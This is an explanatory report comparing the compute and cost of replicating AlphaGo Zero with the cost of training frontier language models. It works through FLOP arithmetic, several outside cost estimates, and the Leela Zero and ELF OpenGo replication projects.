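# The compute cost of replicating AlphaGo Zero and of replicating frontier language models

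## What it means to replicate an AI system, and how the cost is counted

In October 2017, the London laboratory DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its earlier program, AlphaGo, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo had learned in part from 30 million positions played by human experts, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). AlphaGo Zero used none of these. It started with random moves and learned by playing against itself, which is called self-play, on hardware that few other groups could have afforded. Google DeepMind (2026) says it became "arguably the strongest player in history".

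The price of such a program has since fallen sharply. Eric Jang, who wrote AutoGo, a small open codebase for training Go programs, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that work which once took DeepMind a whole team and millions of dollars now takes "a few thousand dollars of rented compute". This is one practitioner's round figure, and he gives AI coding tools some of the credit. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have instead become more expensive to train. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the hardware and energy for the training run of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at $40 million, on the order of ten thousand times Jang's figure, and the largest runs have grown more expensive every year. The contrast comes partly from the technology and partly from the word "replicate", which covers at least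 three different undertakings.

### Repeating a method, matching a level, keeping pace

One way to replicate an AI system is to repeat its published method. Facebook's researchers did this in *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of AlphaGo Zero to chess and the Japanese game shogi. After the company was renamed Meta, a team there attempted the same with OPT-175B, a counterpart to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Repeating a method takes roughly as much computation as the first time, so the cost falls only as fast as computing gets cheaper.

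Matching a fixed level is a looser task, because the builder can use any method, at any later date, to produce a system as good as a named earlier one. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a program, KataGo, that surpassed the final ELF OpenGo model after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors (GPUs). ELF had used thousands of GPUs for two weeks. Wu could use what Go programmers had learned in the meantime, and later builders can also use Wu's work.

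Keeping pace means staying within a given number of months of the leading developer. The target moves, and better methods help the leader as much as the follower. KataGo's history illustrates the difference between reaching a fixed level and keeping pace. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo needed 513 GPU-days on Nvidia's V100 chip to overtake ELF OpenGo and the volunteer project Leela Zero, while its later and stronger networks took the equivalent of more than 15,000. The strongest public Go program of 2022 had therefore used about thirty times the computation needed to overtake the strongest of 2019. Headlines about a group replicating a famous model for a hundredth of the price usually concern a fixed level, and leave open whether the group could keep pace.

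### Where the computation goes

Go has roughly 250 legal moves in a typical position and about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, so no program can search it exhaustively. AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a selective search. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search looks ahead from the current position one playout at a time. A playout follows promising moves down the tree of continuations until it reaches a position not yet in the tree, adds that position, and normally runs the network once to evaluate it.

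After a set number of playouts, the program counts how often the search went through each move. It then picks a move with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the count and τ, the temperature, controls how much the program explores. Suppose three moves have counts of 60, 30 and 10. At τ = 1, the program plays them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At τ = 0.5, it squares the counts first, which raises the first move's probability to 78%. When the game ends, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those of the search and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result. The network can learn from the search because the search looks ahead, which the network alone does not do. The improved network makes the next search better, and the process repeats.

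Most of the computation in this cycle goes into making the data. If the program runs 1,000 playouts per move (a number chosen for illustration), each position in a finished game takes about 1,000 runs of the network to produce. Training on that position once takes about as much computation as three runs, for reasons given below. Even if training goes over each position ten times, it takes the equivalent of only about 30 runs, compared with the 1,000 needed to produce the position. A full training run takes millions of games.

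A language model learns more simply than AlphaGo Zero. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model is given text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining involves no search, and the data doesn't have to be generated because people have already written the text.

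This makes the arithmetic easy to count. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, as the model computes its prediction (the forward pass). Working out how each parameter should change (the backward pass) takes twice as much, another 4. Hence the rule of thumb that Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research institute that tracks AI computing, also uses:

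pretraining compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, so the parameters in the unused subnetworks don't count as active. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, all active, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so its pretraining took 6 × 175 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule ignores some of the work that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, but this is small for most purposes. The factor of three in the Go example also comes from a backward pass taking twice as much compute as a forward pass.

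Developers often don't disclose the number of parameters or tokens. An outsider who knows the hardware can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves). Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for large runs. OpenAI's image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days, which at 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30% is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the growth in training compute up to 2017, uses both methods where possible. The two results differed by 7% for AlexNet, an influential image classifier of 2012, and by about 40% for a later project, Neural Architecture Search. The analysis's estimates were meant to be accurate only to within a factor of two or three, and most compute figures for closed models are best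 read as similarly approximate.

### From operations to dollars

A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, and a TPU-hour the same for a tensor processor, Google's own AI chip. Neither is a fixed amount of computation. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, two and a half times that of the V100. To get from FLOP to money one therefore needs the speed of the chip as well as its price:

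cost in dollars = FLOP needed ÷ (peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation) × price per chip-second

Training GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. An A100 at 40% utilisation performs about 125 trillion useful operations per second, so repeating the run on A100s would take 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 700,000 GPU-hours. Cottier and colleagues' rental estimate for BLOOM, an open model of similar size, works out at $1.71 per A100-hour. At that price, the run would cost about $1.2 million. The same computation would take 1.75 million GPU-hours on V100s at the same utilisation.

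Algorithmic progress lowers the number of FLOP needed. If a better training method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, the cost also falls to a third, with the rest of the formula unchanged. Better hardware gives more peak speed per dollar of chip price. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) uses an estimate that this price-performance doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, a computation from late 2017 would cost about a tenth as much in 2026. The fall that Jang describes, from millions of dollars to thousands, is closer to a factor of a thousand. The comparison is loose, because his "millions" include research as well as computing and the hardware trend leaves out one-time gains from lower-precision arithmetic, but cheaper chips alone seem unlikely to account for the fall.

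Export controls, the American rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, can instead raise the cost through several terms at once. A developer who cannot buy the best chips may have to use slower ones or pay a premium for fast ones. If the chips it can get exchange data more slowly, utilisation also falls. Controls can also limit how many chips the developer can assemble, which the formula does not include. The 700,000 GPU-hours above take 29 days on 1,000 chips and 290 days on 100. The dollar cost is the same, but 290 days is too long for a developer trying to keep pace.

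### One run, several prices

The last term, the price of a chip-second, is the hardest to set because there are three defensible ways to do it. A cloud company's rental price covers the chip, electricity, maintenance and the company's profit, so Epoch AI treats it as an upper bound on what a run costs a developer with its own machines. The amortised cost counts only the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up. The purchase price is what a developer pays to buy the cluster.

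Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year, in line with the rate at which newer chips improve. On that assumption, a 60-day run on a $10 million cluster uses up a little over $500,000 of the hardware's value. Epoch AI earlier assumed that a developer replaces its chips after two years of use, which puts the same run at about $820,000. Neither figure includes electricity. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy, compared with $40 million for amortised hardware and energy. Estimates based on rental prices are, on average, about twice as high as amortised ones.

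Cost estimates for OPT-175B can be checked against Meta's training log, which records 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour for the whole cluster, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues had estimated from the outside that the run cost $1.5 million at rental prices and $700,000 by amortisation. The highest of these three figures for the same run is almost three times the lowest. The rental price is the relevant one for a university group or a hobbyist, as it is in Jang's estimate. A company that already has a data centre full of chips can reasonably use the amortised cost. A newcomer who wants to train frontier models (those among the most capable of their time) year after year has to raise something like the purchase price.

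All of these prices cover only the final training run, which produced the released model. Developers also pay for experiments, failed attempts and staff. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a whole project takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run, with a median of 2.2. The evidence for this range is uneven. For GPT-3, it shows only that smaller versions of the model added at least 14%, while in the BLOOM project the smaller models took about 63% of all the compute. A replicator may still need many experiments, even though someone else has already found out what works. OPT-175B was an attempt to replicate GPT-3, and its developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. For the four language models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, researchers and engineers accounted for 29–49% of the full development cost, including their company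 shares.

### A common starting point

AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 are a good pair to compare because DeepMind and OpenAI used similar amounts of compute to train them. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports a calculation by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, took only 1.5 times the training compute of AlphaGo Zero, the most compute-intensive of 2017. The ratio is rough, because Sevilla and colleagues treat individual estimates as uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which is enough to reverse the order. Some estimates of AlphaGo Zero's compute put the two about level.

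According to Epoch AI, AlphaGo Zero and its immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Master, were the first models to exceed 10²³ FLOP, and they took more than ten times the compute of any earlier model. No other developer published a model of similar scale until 2020. Language models then used far more compute. Epoch AI has identified at least 33 publicly disclosed models that took 10²⁵ FLOP or more, over thirty times as much as GPT-3.

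The size of the original computation therefore cannot explain why an individual can now afford to train a superhuman Go program but not a frontier language model. Jang spent a few thousand dollars to match a level of play that DeepMind reached in 2017. The comparable figure for language models is what it costs today to train a model as good as GPT-3.

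## AlphaGo Zero: estimates of what the original training run cost

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, and the longer run took about twelve times as much computation as the shorter one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes both. In the shorter run, a network of 20 residual blocks (stacked pairs of layers) played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. In the longer run, a network of 40 blocks played 29 million games in about 40 days. The program ran 1,600 playouts before each self-play move, taking about 0.4 seconds per move.

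The 40-day run produced a stronger program than the three-day run. After 36 hours of training, the three-day version had overtaken the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and at the end of training it beat that program 100 games to 0. The 40-day version won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A group that only wants a superhuman program could therefore stop halfway through the three-day run, but equaling DeepMind's best Go program of 2017 would mean paying for something like the 40-day run.

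Neither price can be calculated directly from the paper, because Silver and colleagues didn't report how many machines played the self-play games. They reported the hardware that adjusted the network (64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers) and the hardware that played the matches (one machine with four TPUs). But in the three-day training run, adjusting the network took the equivalent of 4.3 billion network runs (700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, at three runs per position), less than 0.3% of the 1.6 trillion that self-play took at about 200 moves a game. DeepMind also tested every thousandth version of the network in 400 games against the best one so far. Those tests add 280,000 games, or about 6%, which the outside estimates leave out.

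### Pascutto's estimate of 1,700 years

One of the first outsiders to attempt the sum was Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who later started the volunteer project Leela Zero. On 20 October 2017, within days of DeepMind's announcement, he opened the thread *Zero performance* (2017) on a mailing list for Go programmers. He had rebuilt the network and timed it on a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card made for computer games. The card evaluated positions in batches of eight and needed 93 seconds for 2,000 batches. One move takes 1,600 evaluations, or 200 batches, so the card would need 9.3 seconds where DeepMind's hardware needed 0.4. Pascutto guessed that a game lasts about 200 moves:

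29,000,000 games × 200 moves × 9.3 seconds ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 1,700 years

He expected perhaps ten volunteers to join a shared effort, or 80 with a lot of luck. With one card each, ten people would need 170 years and 80 would need about 20. His first estimate was only seven GPU-years (64 GPUs × 40 days), because he had mistaken the 64 GPUs for all of DeepMind's hardware. The increase surprised him, and he wrote, "Someone please tell me I missed a factor of 100 or more somewhere."

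A list member called David replied that the calculation looked reasonable, but he questioned the size of the network. He thought Pascutto had timed the 40-block network, while the paper's comparisons seemed to him to use 20 blocks, which would halve the time. This objection matters for the three-day run, but it doesn't lower the 1,700 years, because DeepMind used 40 blocks for those 29 million games. If David was right about what Pascutto had timed, the 20-block network would need about 4.65 seconds a move on the same card, and the three-day run's 4.9 million games would take about 144 years. If Pascutto had timed 20 blocks, both figures would double.

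David also pointed out two ways to use less compute. Someone satisfied with professional strength could train for half as long, and someone who didn't need to show that a program can learn Go without human games could start with them. Either change would help to reach a given level of play, though the result wouldn't be a replication of DeepMind's experiment.

### One TPU per move or four

DeepMind finished in 40 days because it ran many games at once. The number of machines follows from the published figures, if each machine plays one game at a time:

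machines = games × moves per game × seconds per move ÷ length of the run in seconds

Dan Huang used this method in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018). At 0.4 seconds a move, one machine with four TPUs could make 648,000 moves in three days, enough for about 3,000 games, so he ruled out a single machine. Playing 4.9 million games of 211 moves each in three days would take 4.9 million × 211 × 0.4 ÷ 259,200, or 1,595 machines. He assumed that each had four TPUs, like the machine used in the matches, which gave 6,380 TPUs. At $6.50 per TPU-hour, the price he took from Google's cloud service in March 2018, 72 hours would cost $2,986,822.

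Huang estimated that the 40-day run cost $35,354,222, and his arithmetic is correct given his assumptions. He doubled the time per move to 0.8 seconds because the larger network has twice as many layers. Silver and colleagues give only one figure, 0.4 seconds, so the doubling is an inference, though probably a good one. It raises the number of machines needed for the long run from 708 to 1,416. The higher number is close to the 1,595 for the short run, as one would expect if DeepMind used the same pool of hardware for both.

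An earlier analysis, *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), on the programmer's blog Modern Descartes, estimated far fewer chips. It multiplied 5 million games by 250 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move to get 500 million seconds of computing, or about 2,000 TPUs working for three days. According to the post, Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and co-author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, confirmed the number.

The two results differ by a factor of about 3.2, almost entirely because one assumes four TPUs per move and the other one. The difference in assumed game length slightly narrows the gap. With 211 moves in both calculations, the result is 1,595 TPUs at one TPU per move and 6,380 at four.

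AlphaZero, whose number of self-play chips was published, provides another way to test the two assumptions against each other. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program used 5,000 first-generation TPUs for 34 hours to play 21 million games of Go, at 800 playouts and 0.2 seconds a move. That is 4,000 playouts a second, the same speed as AlphaGo Zero. Over 34 hours, 5,000 TPUs provide 612 million seconds of computing time. With one TPU per move, that is enough for 3.06 billion moves, or 146 per game. With four, it is enough for only 36 moves per game, far too few for a normal game of Go.

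Even 146 moves per game is short compared with the 211 and 250 that the two outside estimates assumed. DeepMind's program resigned games that it had clearly lost, which would shorten the average, and a TPU may have worked on more than one game at a time. Both explanations imply less hardware per game than is usually assumed, so neither supports four TPUs per move. One TPU per move fits the published figures much better, though four isn't absurd, since DeepMind used four TPUs per search in its matches and evidently had thousands of the chips.

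### Checking the rental price against the operations

Huang may also have applied the price incorrectly. Google charged $6.50 an hour for a "Cloud TPU", a device with four chips and a combined peak of 180 trillion FLOP per second, according to AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* (2018). Huang charged $6.50 for each of the four TPUs in a machine. If he should have charged it once per machine, the 40-day run would have cost $8.8 million. Also reducing the hardware to one TPU per move would lower the cost to $2.2 million, but that assumes a rented chip could do the work of one of DeepMind's, and a count of the operations shows that it could not.

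Each layer of the network computes 256 numbers at each of the board's 361 points, as Modern Descartes explains, and each number depends on a 3 × 3 × 256 block of numbers in the layer before. One layer therefore takes 361 × 256 × 2,304, or about 213 million, multiplications and as many additions. The 40-block network has 80 such layers, so evaluating one position takes about 34 billion FLOP. At 211 moves a game, the number of evaluations in the 40-day run was 29 million × 211 × 1,600, or 9.8 trillion. Multiplying the two gives:

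9.8 × 10¹² evaluations × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP ≈ 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about as much compute as GPT-3's training took. The three-day run, with a network half as deep and about a sixth as many games, comes to 2.8 × 10²² FLOP. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) used a figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). That is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, half of the estimate above for the larger run. A twofold difference is normal for such estimates.

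A Cloud TPU running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 1.3 million hours to perform the 40-day run's 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. At $6.50 an hour, that run would cost $8.4 million and the three-day run about $710,000. Even at full peak speed, the 40-day run would cost $3.4 million, which rules out the $2.2 million estimate. Huang's $35 million would mean that the rented devices ran at less than 10% of their peak speed, which is possible for a poorly optimised program but well below the usual 30–50%. His estimate was therefore probably about four times too high, and repeating the 40-day run in early 2018 would have cost an outsider roughly $8 million or $9 million.

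### DeepMind's own cost: the $10 million and $35 million figures

DeepMind had no need to rent chips at the public price, so its own cost has to be estimated separately. Carey, writing as a guest on the AI Impacts blog, put it at roughly $10 million, including the experiments that preceded the final run. His first estimate started from a press report that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had said the system trained on hardware worth as much as $35 million. Other DeepMind projects also used that hardware. After allowing for the sharing and for costs such as electricity, Carey arrived at $10–30 million. His second estimate started from public cloud prices, at which the final run would have cost $35 million. He guessed that Google's internal costs were a tenth of what it charged customers, which gave about $3 million for the final run and $3–10 million for the whole experiment.

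The two $35 million figures match only by coincidence. Hassabis was referring to the purchase price of machines that DeepMind still had after the run. The cloud figure, which is the same as Huang's, is the cost of renting Google's chips for 40 days.

Both of Carey's lines of argument seem to give too high a figure for the final run alone. Charging AlphaGo Zero with $10 million or more of a $35 million cluster assumes that one project used up a large part of the hardware's value. At the depreciation rates that Cottier and colleagues and Epoch AI assume, 40 days on the entire cluster uses up only $1.2 million to $1.9 million, excluding electricity. Dividing the corrected cloud price of $8–9 million by the assumed tenfold margin gives less than $1 million. But that margin was only a guess, and Cottier and colleagues' rental estimates for other models average only twice their amortised ones,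 a ratio that would give a little over $4 million. Somewhere between $1 million and $4 million seems reasonable for the final run.

The $10 million is easier to defend as a figure for the whole project. Silver and colleagues tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run, then tuned them again with the three-day network before starting the 40-day run. They also trained other networks, some on human games and some with the older AlphaGo design, to find out which changes mattered. They did not report how much compute this work took. Cottier and colleagues' median ratio of a project's total compute to that of its final run is 2.2. At that ratio, the project would have cost DeepMind between $2 million and $9 million before salaries, which puts Carey's $10 million slightly above the range.

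### AlphaZero's TPU-years

AlphaZero learned Go with a slightly simplified version of the same method. DeepMind published the number of chips it used, but gave two different lengths for the run. The preprint of December 2017 gives 34 hours of self-play on 5,000 chips, or 19 TPU-years. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported 13 days on the same number of chips, or 178 TPU-years, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go*, also gives 13 days.

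Wu gave a third figure when he introduced KataGo, putting AlphaZero's Go run at "about 41 TPU-years". That equals 5,000 TPUs running for three days, which matches neither of DeepMind's reports, although Wu cites the later one. Replacing his figure with one of DeepMind's can therefore shift a comparison between KataGo and AlphaZero by a factor of four in one direction or two in the other. The mismatch does not affect the fifty-fold reduction in compute Wu claimed for KataGo, because he measured it against ELF OpenGo.

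AlphaZero is also an imperfect stand-in for AlphaGo Zero. In both the preprint and the later paper, it won about 60% of its games against the three-day version, and DeepMind did not try to repeat the 40-day run. With one TPU per move, the three-day version needed only 13 TPU-years. AlphaGo Zero could learn more from each game because DeepMind turned each training position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't change the meaning of a Go position. DeepMind left this out of AlphaZero so that the same program could also learn chess and shogi, where the method doesn't work.

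Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero reached similar strength in every independent run, so a replicator with a correct program should not have to pay for many attempts. DeepMind (2018) compares the speed of a first-generation TPU running a trained network with that of Nvidia's Titan V, a graphics card that anyone could buy. By that comparison, the 40-day run at one TPU per move would have taken about 155 years on a single Titan V, much less than on Pascutto's older card but still far beyond one person's means.

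### The estimates side by side

The figures below are not rival answers to one question, since they refer to different runs and count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pascutto | 40-day run, self-play on GTX 1080 Ti cards | 1,700 GPU-years |
| Modern Descartes | Three-day run, one TPU per move | 2,000 TPUs (16 TPU-years) |
| Huang | Three-day run, four TPUs per move at $6.50 each per hour | $2,986,822 (52 TPU-years) |
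| Huang | 40-day run, same assumptions, 0.8 seconds a move | $35,354,222 (620 TPU-years) |
| Carey | DeepMind's own computing cost, with earlier experiments | About $10 million |
| Hassabis, quoted by Carey | Purchase price of hardware shared with other projects | Up to $35 million |
| Silver and colleagues' preprint | AlphaZero's Go run, 34 hours | 19 TPU-years |
| Wu | AlphaZero's Go run, "several days" | 41 TPU-years |
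| Silver and colleagues' later paper | AlphaZero's Go run, 13 days | 178 TPU-years |
| Count of operations | Three-day run, Cloud TPU rental in early 2018 | $0.3–1.1 million |
| Count of operations | 40-day run, Cloud TPU rental in early 2018 | $4–13 million |

The ranges in the last two rows come from varying the least certain inputs. The low end assumes 146 moves a game, 50% utilisation and 20% fewer network evaluations, because a search can reuse its results when it reaches the same position by another route (Wu made the same allowance for ELF OpenGo). The high end assumes 250 moves, 30% utilisation and no reuse. A defensible estimate for repeating the 40-day run once on hardware rented in early 2018 is $4–13 million, excluding the cost of test games, failed attempts and staff.

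## Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo: repeating the method with volunteers and with a corporate cluster

Renting the hardware for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run would have cost an outsider millions of dollars in early 2018. Around that time, two groups repeated DeepMind's method, one on volunteers' home computers and the other on a corporate cluster. Pascutto released Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, five days after posting his 1,700-year estimate, and asked strangers to help. Facebook's researchers trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 GPUs. Both programs follow DeepMind's papers closely, so the two projects mainly show where a replicator can find the computation and show little about how to do without it.

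### How Leela Zero divided the work

A volunteer downloaded a small program, the client, and left it running. The client fetched the current network from the project's server, played a game against itself, uploaded the game and began another. According to Leela Zero's README, a volunteer who wanted to stop only had to close the program's window. Pascutto trained new networks on recent games (the latest 500,000 by late 2019). Each candidate then played a match of about 400 games against the best network so far, and if it won 55% or more, the clients switched to it. DeepMind had used the same threshold for AlphaGo Zero.

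Self-play suits volunteers' computers because the network fits on one consumer graphics card. In the *Zero performance* thread, Pascutto reported that running the full 40-block network took about 2 gigabytes of memory on his GTX 1080 Ti. Training it on the same card, 32 positions at a time, took 10.3 of the 11.2 gigabytes available, so asking volunteers to train it would have excluded most of them.

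The games are also independent, so clients never have to exchange data with each other, and if one disconnects, the project loses only an unfinished game. Machines that train one network together have to exchange updates constantly, which is the main obstacle to training language models on home computers.

Little data has to cross the internet. For each position, a Leela Zero client records where the stones stood over the last eight moves, the search's probability for each of 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass), and the eventual winner. Each position takes roughly 2.5 kilobytes as uncompressed text, so a game of 200 moves takes half a megabyte. Pascutto's card would take 31 minutes to play that game with the 40-block network, at the 9.3 seconds a move he had measured. The upload therefore averages about 2 kilobits a second, which a dial-up modem could have handled. The network file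 is larger, at just under 200 megabytes (47 million parameters at four bytes each), but a client needs a new copy only when the network changes.

That leaves the training, which one person could do centrally. Pascutto calculated that a single GTX 1080 Ti could process 1,000 of DeepMind's training batches in about four and a half hours. The same card would then need eight and a half days to play the 400 test games.

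### Why the project did not take decades

Pascutto attracted far more volunteers than the 10 to 80 he had expected. In the European Go Federation's interview *Gian-Carlo Pascutto* (May 2018), he said the number was "generally over 500". *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul*, a feature in the Shanghai newspaper SHINE, reported that about 500 people connected every day and that the number online had never fallen below 200. If each volunteer had run a GTX 1080 Ti around the clock, 500 of them would have cut the 1,700 years to 3.4, and 200 would have cut it to 8.5.

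The real contribution was probably smaller, because many volunteers must have had slower cards. Pascutto told SHINE that the project was "probably several hundred times slower" than the 5,000 TPUs DeepMind used for AlphaZero, and he counted each TPU as about four high-end graphics cards. By that count, 200–500 high-end cards would be only 40–100 times slower. Leela Chess Zero (2018), a post by the sister project for chess, counts a TPU as ten GTX 1080 Tis, which would make them 100–250 times slower, closer to his estimate. Either way, the volunteers could not have played DeepMind's 29 million games with a 40-block network in two years.

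The project avoided this by starting with much smaller networks. On the mailing list, Álvaro Begué had suggested halving both the number of blocks and the number of filters (the values that each layer computes at every point of the board). Halving the blocks halves the computation, and halving the filters quarters it, because each layer then has half as many values to compute and each value depends on half as many inputs. Together, these changes cut the computation per playout by a factor of eight. Pascutto added that 400 playouts per move might be enough instead of 1,600, which would bring the total reduction to a factor of 32. The 1,700 years for one card would then fall to 53, or about five years with ten cards.

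Leela Zero's first network, released on 10 November 2017, had a single block with eight filters. A small network cannot play as well as a large one, but Pascutto wrote that "nothing is lost from starting small" because "you can bootstrap a bigger network from the data". The project moved to larger networks over the following year or so.

| Network size (blocks × filters) | Where it stood in the run | Computation per playout, relative to 40 × 256 |
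|---|---|---|
| 1 × 8 | First network, November 2017 | Under 0.1% |
| 6 × 128 | Network 90 | About 4% |
| 15 × 192 | In use by 25 April 2018; network 157 was the last | About 21% |
| 20 × 256 | Intermediate step | 50% |
| 40 × 256 | Network 200, and the last network of all | 100% |

The percentages come from the same rule, multiplying the number of blocks by the square of the number of filters, except for the tiny first network, where other parts of the calculation account for most of the computation. A game at the 6 × 128 stage took about a twenty-seventh of the computation Pascutto had assumed. The total number of games was also lower for much of the project. A post in the *Leela Zero progress thread*, on a Go server's forum, put it at 11.4 million when the networks were already large.

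Larger networks eventually made the program stronger. Moving to 20 blocks didn't help at first, according to the same thread, but later networks of that size did better. In a test posted to *LZ's progression*, a thread on another Go forum, network 200, which had 40 blocks, beat the smaller network 157 by 17 games to 3. Both had the same thinking time on the same card, which meant the larger network could run far fewer playouts.

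Faster code also helped, though its effect is harder to estimate. Volunteer programmers contributed improvements that Pascutto praised in the interview. Leela Zero's README mentions Winograd transformations, a way to apply the network's 3 × 3 filters with fewer multiplications. The program also used OpenCL, a programming standard that works on both AMD and Nvidia cards, so more people could take part.

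About four months after the volunteers began, Leela Zero had beaten strong professionals, including national champions, on the Chinese platform Yike Weiqi, though it still made some amateurish mistakes. By then it had also become stronger than Pascutto's earlier program Leela, which learned from human games, and then stronger than every other public program. In late April 2018 it finished third in an international computer tournament in Fuzhou. Pascutto said in the May interview that he was sure it had surpassed humans.

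### ELF OpenGo: two weeks on 2,000 GPUs

Facebook's run was shorter and far better documented. *ELF OpenGo* reports using 2,000 Nvidia V100s for self-play and eight for training. The network had 20 blocks and the search used 1,600 playouts per move, both the same as in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. The run lasted about 16 days and produced about 20 million games, and the model reached superhuman strength after nine days.

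Sixteen days on 2,000 GPUs comes to 88 GPU-years. The team took its final network from a point 86% of the way through, after a little under 14 days, so that network cost roughly 74–76 GPU-years. Each V100 made about one move a second. Over the whole run, that gives:

2,000 GPUs × 16 days × 86,400 moves a day ≈ 2.8 billion moves, or about 138 a game

Self-play took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, at 1,600 playouts a move and 17 billion FLOP per playout (half the figure for the 40-block network). Renting Cloud TPUs for this in early 2018 would have cost about $1.9 million, on the same assumptions as for AlphaGo Zero. Facebook used a network of the same size as in DeepMind's three-day run but played four times as many games, so the replication was no cheaper than that run. Its 20 million games are closer to the 21 million in DeepMind's AlphaZero preprint.

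Most of the engineering went into keeping the GPUs busy. A GPU works efficiently only when it evaluates many positions at once, so the team ran 32 self-play processes on each one and grouped their positions into batches of up to 128. But each game then took about an hour, while training produced a new network every 10–15 minutes. The team first used AlphaGo Zero's procedure, in which the machines dropped their unfinished games whenever a new network passed its test matches. They then switched to AlphaZero's procedure, which has no test matches and lets a game continue with the newest network. Self-play became more than five times faster. When the team trained two small networks for 12 hours, one by each procedure, the one trained with AlphaZero's procedure won all 100 games between them.

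The pool of recent games already mixed the play of more than 25 networks, and the team found that also mixing networks within a single game had only a mild effect. This helps explain why slow home computers were useful to Leela Zero, since a game is still worth learning from even if a better network appears before it ends.

The best-known evidence of ELF's strength is its 20–0 record against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. It played on a single GPU with 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 playouts, while the humans had no time limit. But the program that played those games was a prototype the team had trained by April 2018, before the 16-day run. The team could not reproduce it because they had changed the code during its training. The final network beat the prototype in about 60% of games, so it is reasonable to infer that it is superhuman too. The figure of 74–76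 GPU-years excludes the prototype and all the team's other experiments.

The ELF OpenGo researchers call their network "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's 20-block networks, but they could not test this because DeepMind had released neither its code nor its networks. Like AlphaGo Zero, ELF was slow to learn ladders, which are long forced sequences that human beginners pick up from a few examples. It still misread some ladders at the end of training.

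Facebook AI (2019) published its code but acknowledged that "most researchers will not be able to reproduce our results" because of the computation required. It therefore also released the 20 million games and the 1,500 intermediate networks that had played them. Training on the games took the equivalent of about 9 billion network evaluations (1.5 million batches of 2,048 positions, at three evaluations each), compared with 4.4 trillion to play them. Someone who trained on Facebook's games could match its program's level of play with less than 1% of the computation, but would not be repeating the experiment.

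### What Leela Zero gained from Facebook's computation

Leela Zero's volunteers were among the first to benefit from ELF OpenGo. FAIR, Facebook's AI research group, released the code and the first trained network on 2 May 2018, according to its slides. ELF's prototype had beaten Leela Zero's network of 25 April by 980 games to 18. Within days, users in *LZ's progression* (2018) reported that ELF's network was winning about 94% of games against Leela Zero's latest network, and the project had begun adding ELF's games to its training data.

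Progress then sped up. Between 22 April and 2 May, a new Leela Zero network had passed the test every three or four days, but six passed in the following week. The timing suggests that ELF's games helped, although the project changed one of its self-play settings at about the same time. Wu also thinks that ELF's data probably made Leela Zero learn faster than it would have on its own. Leela Zero had beaten professionals before Facebook released anything, so the volunteers had already shown that the method worked. Its later strength is partly due to Facebook's cluster, and counts of volunteers' hours leave out that computation.

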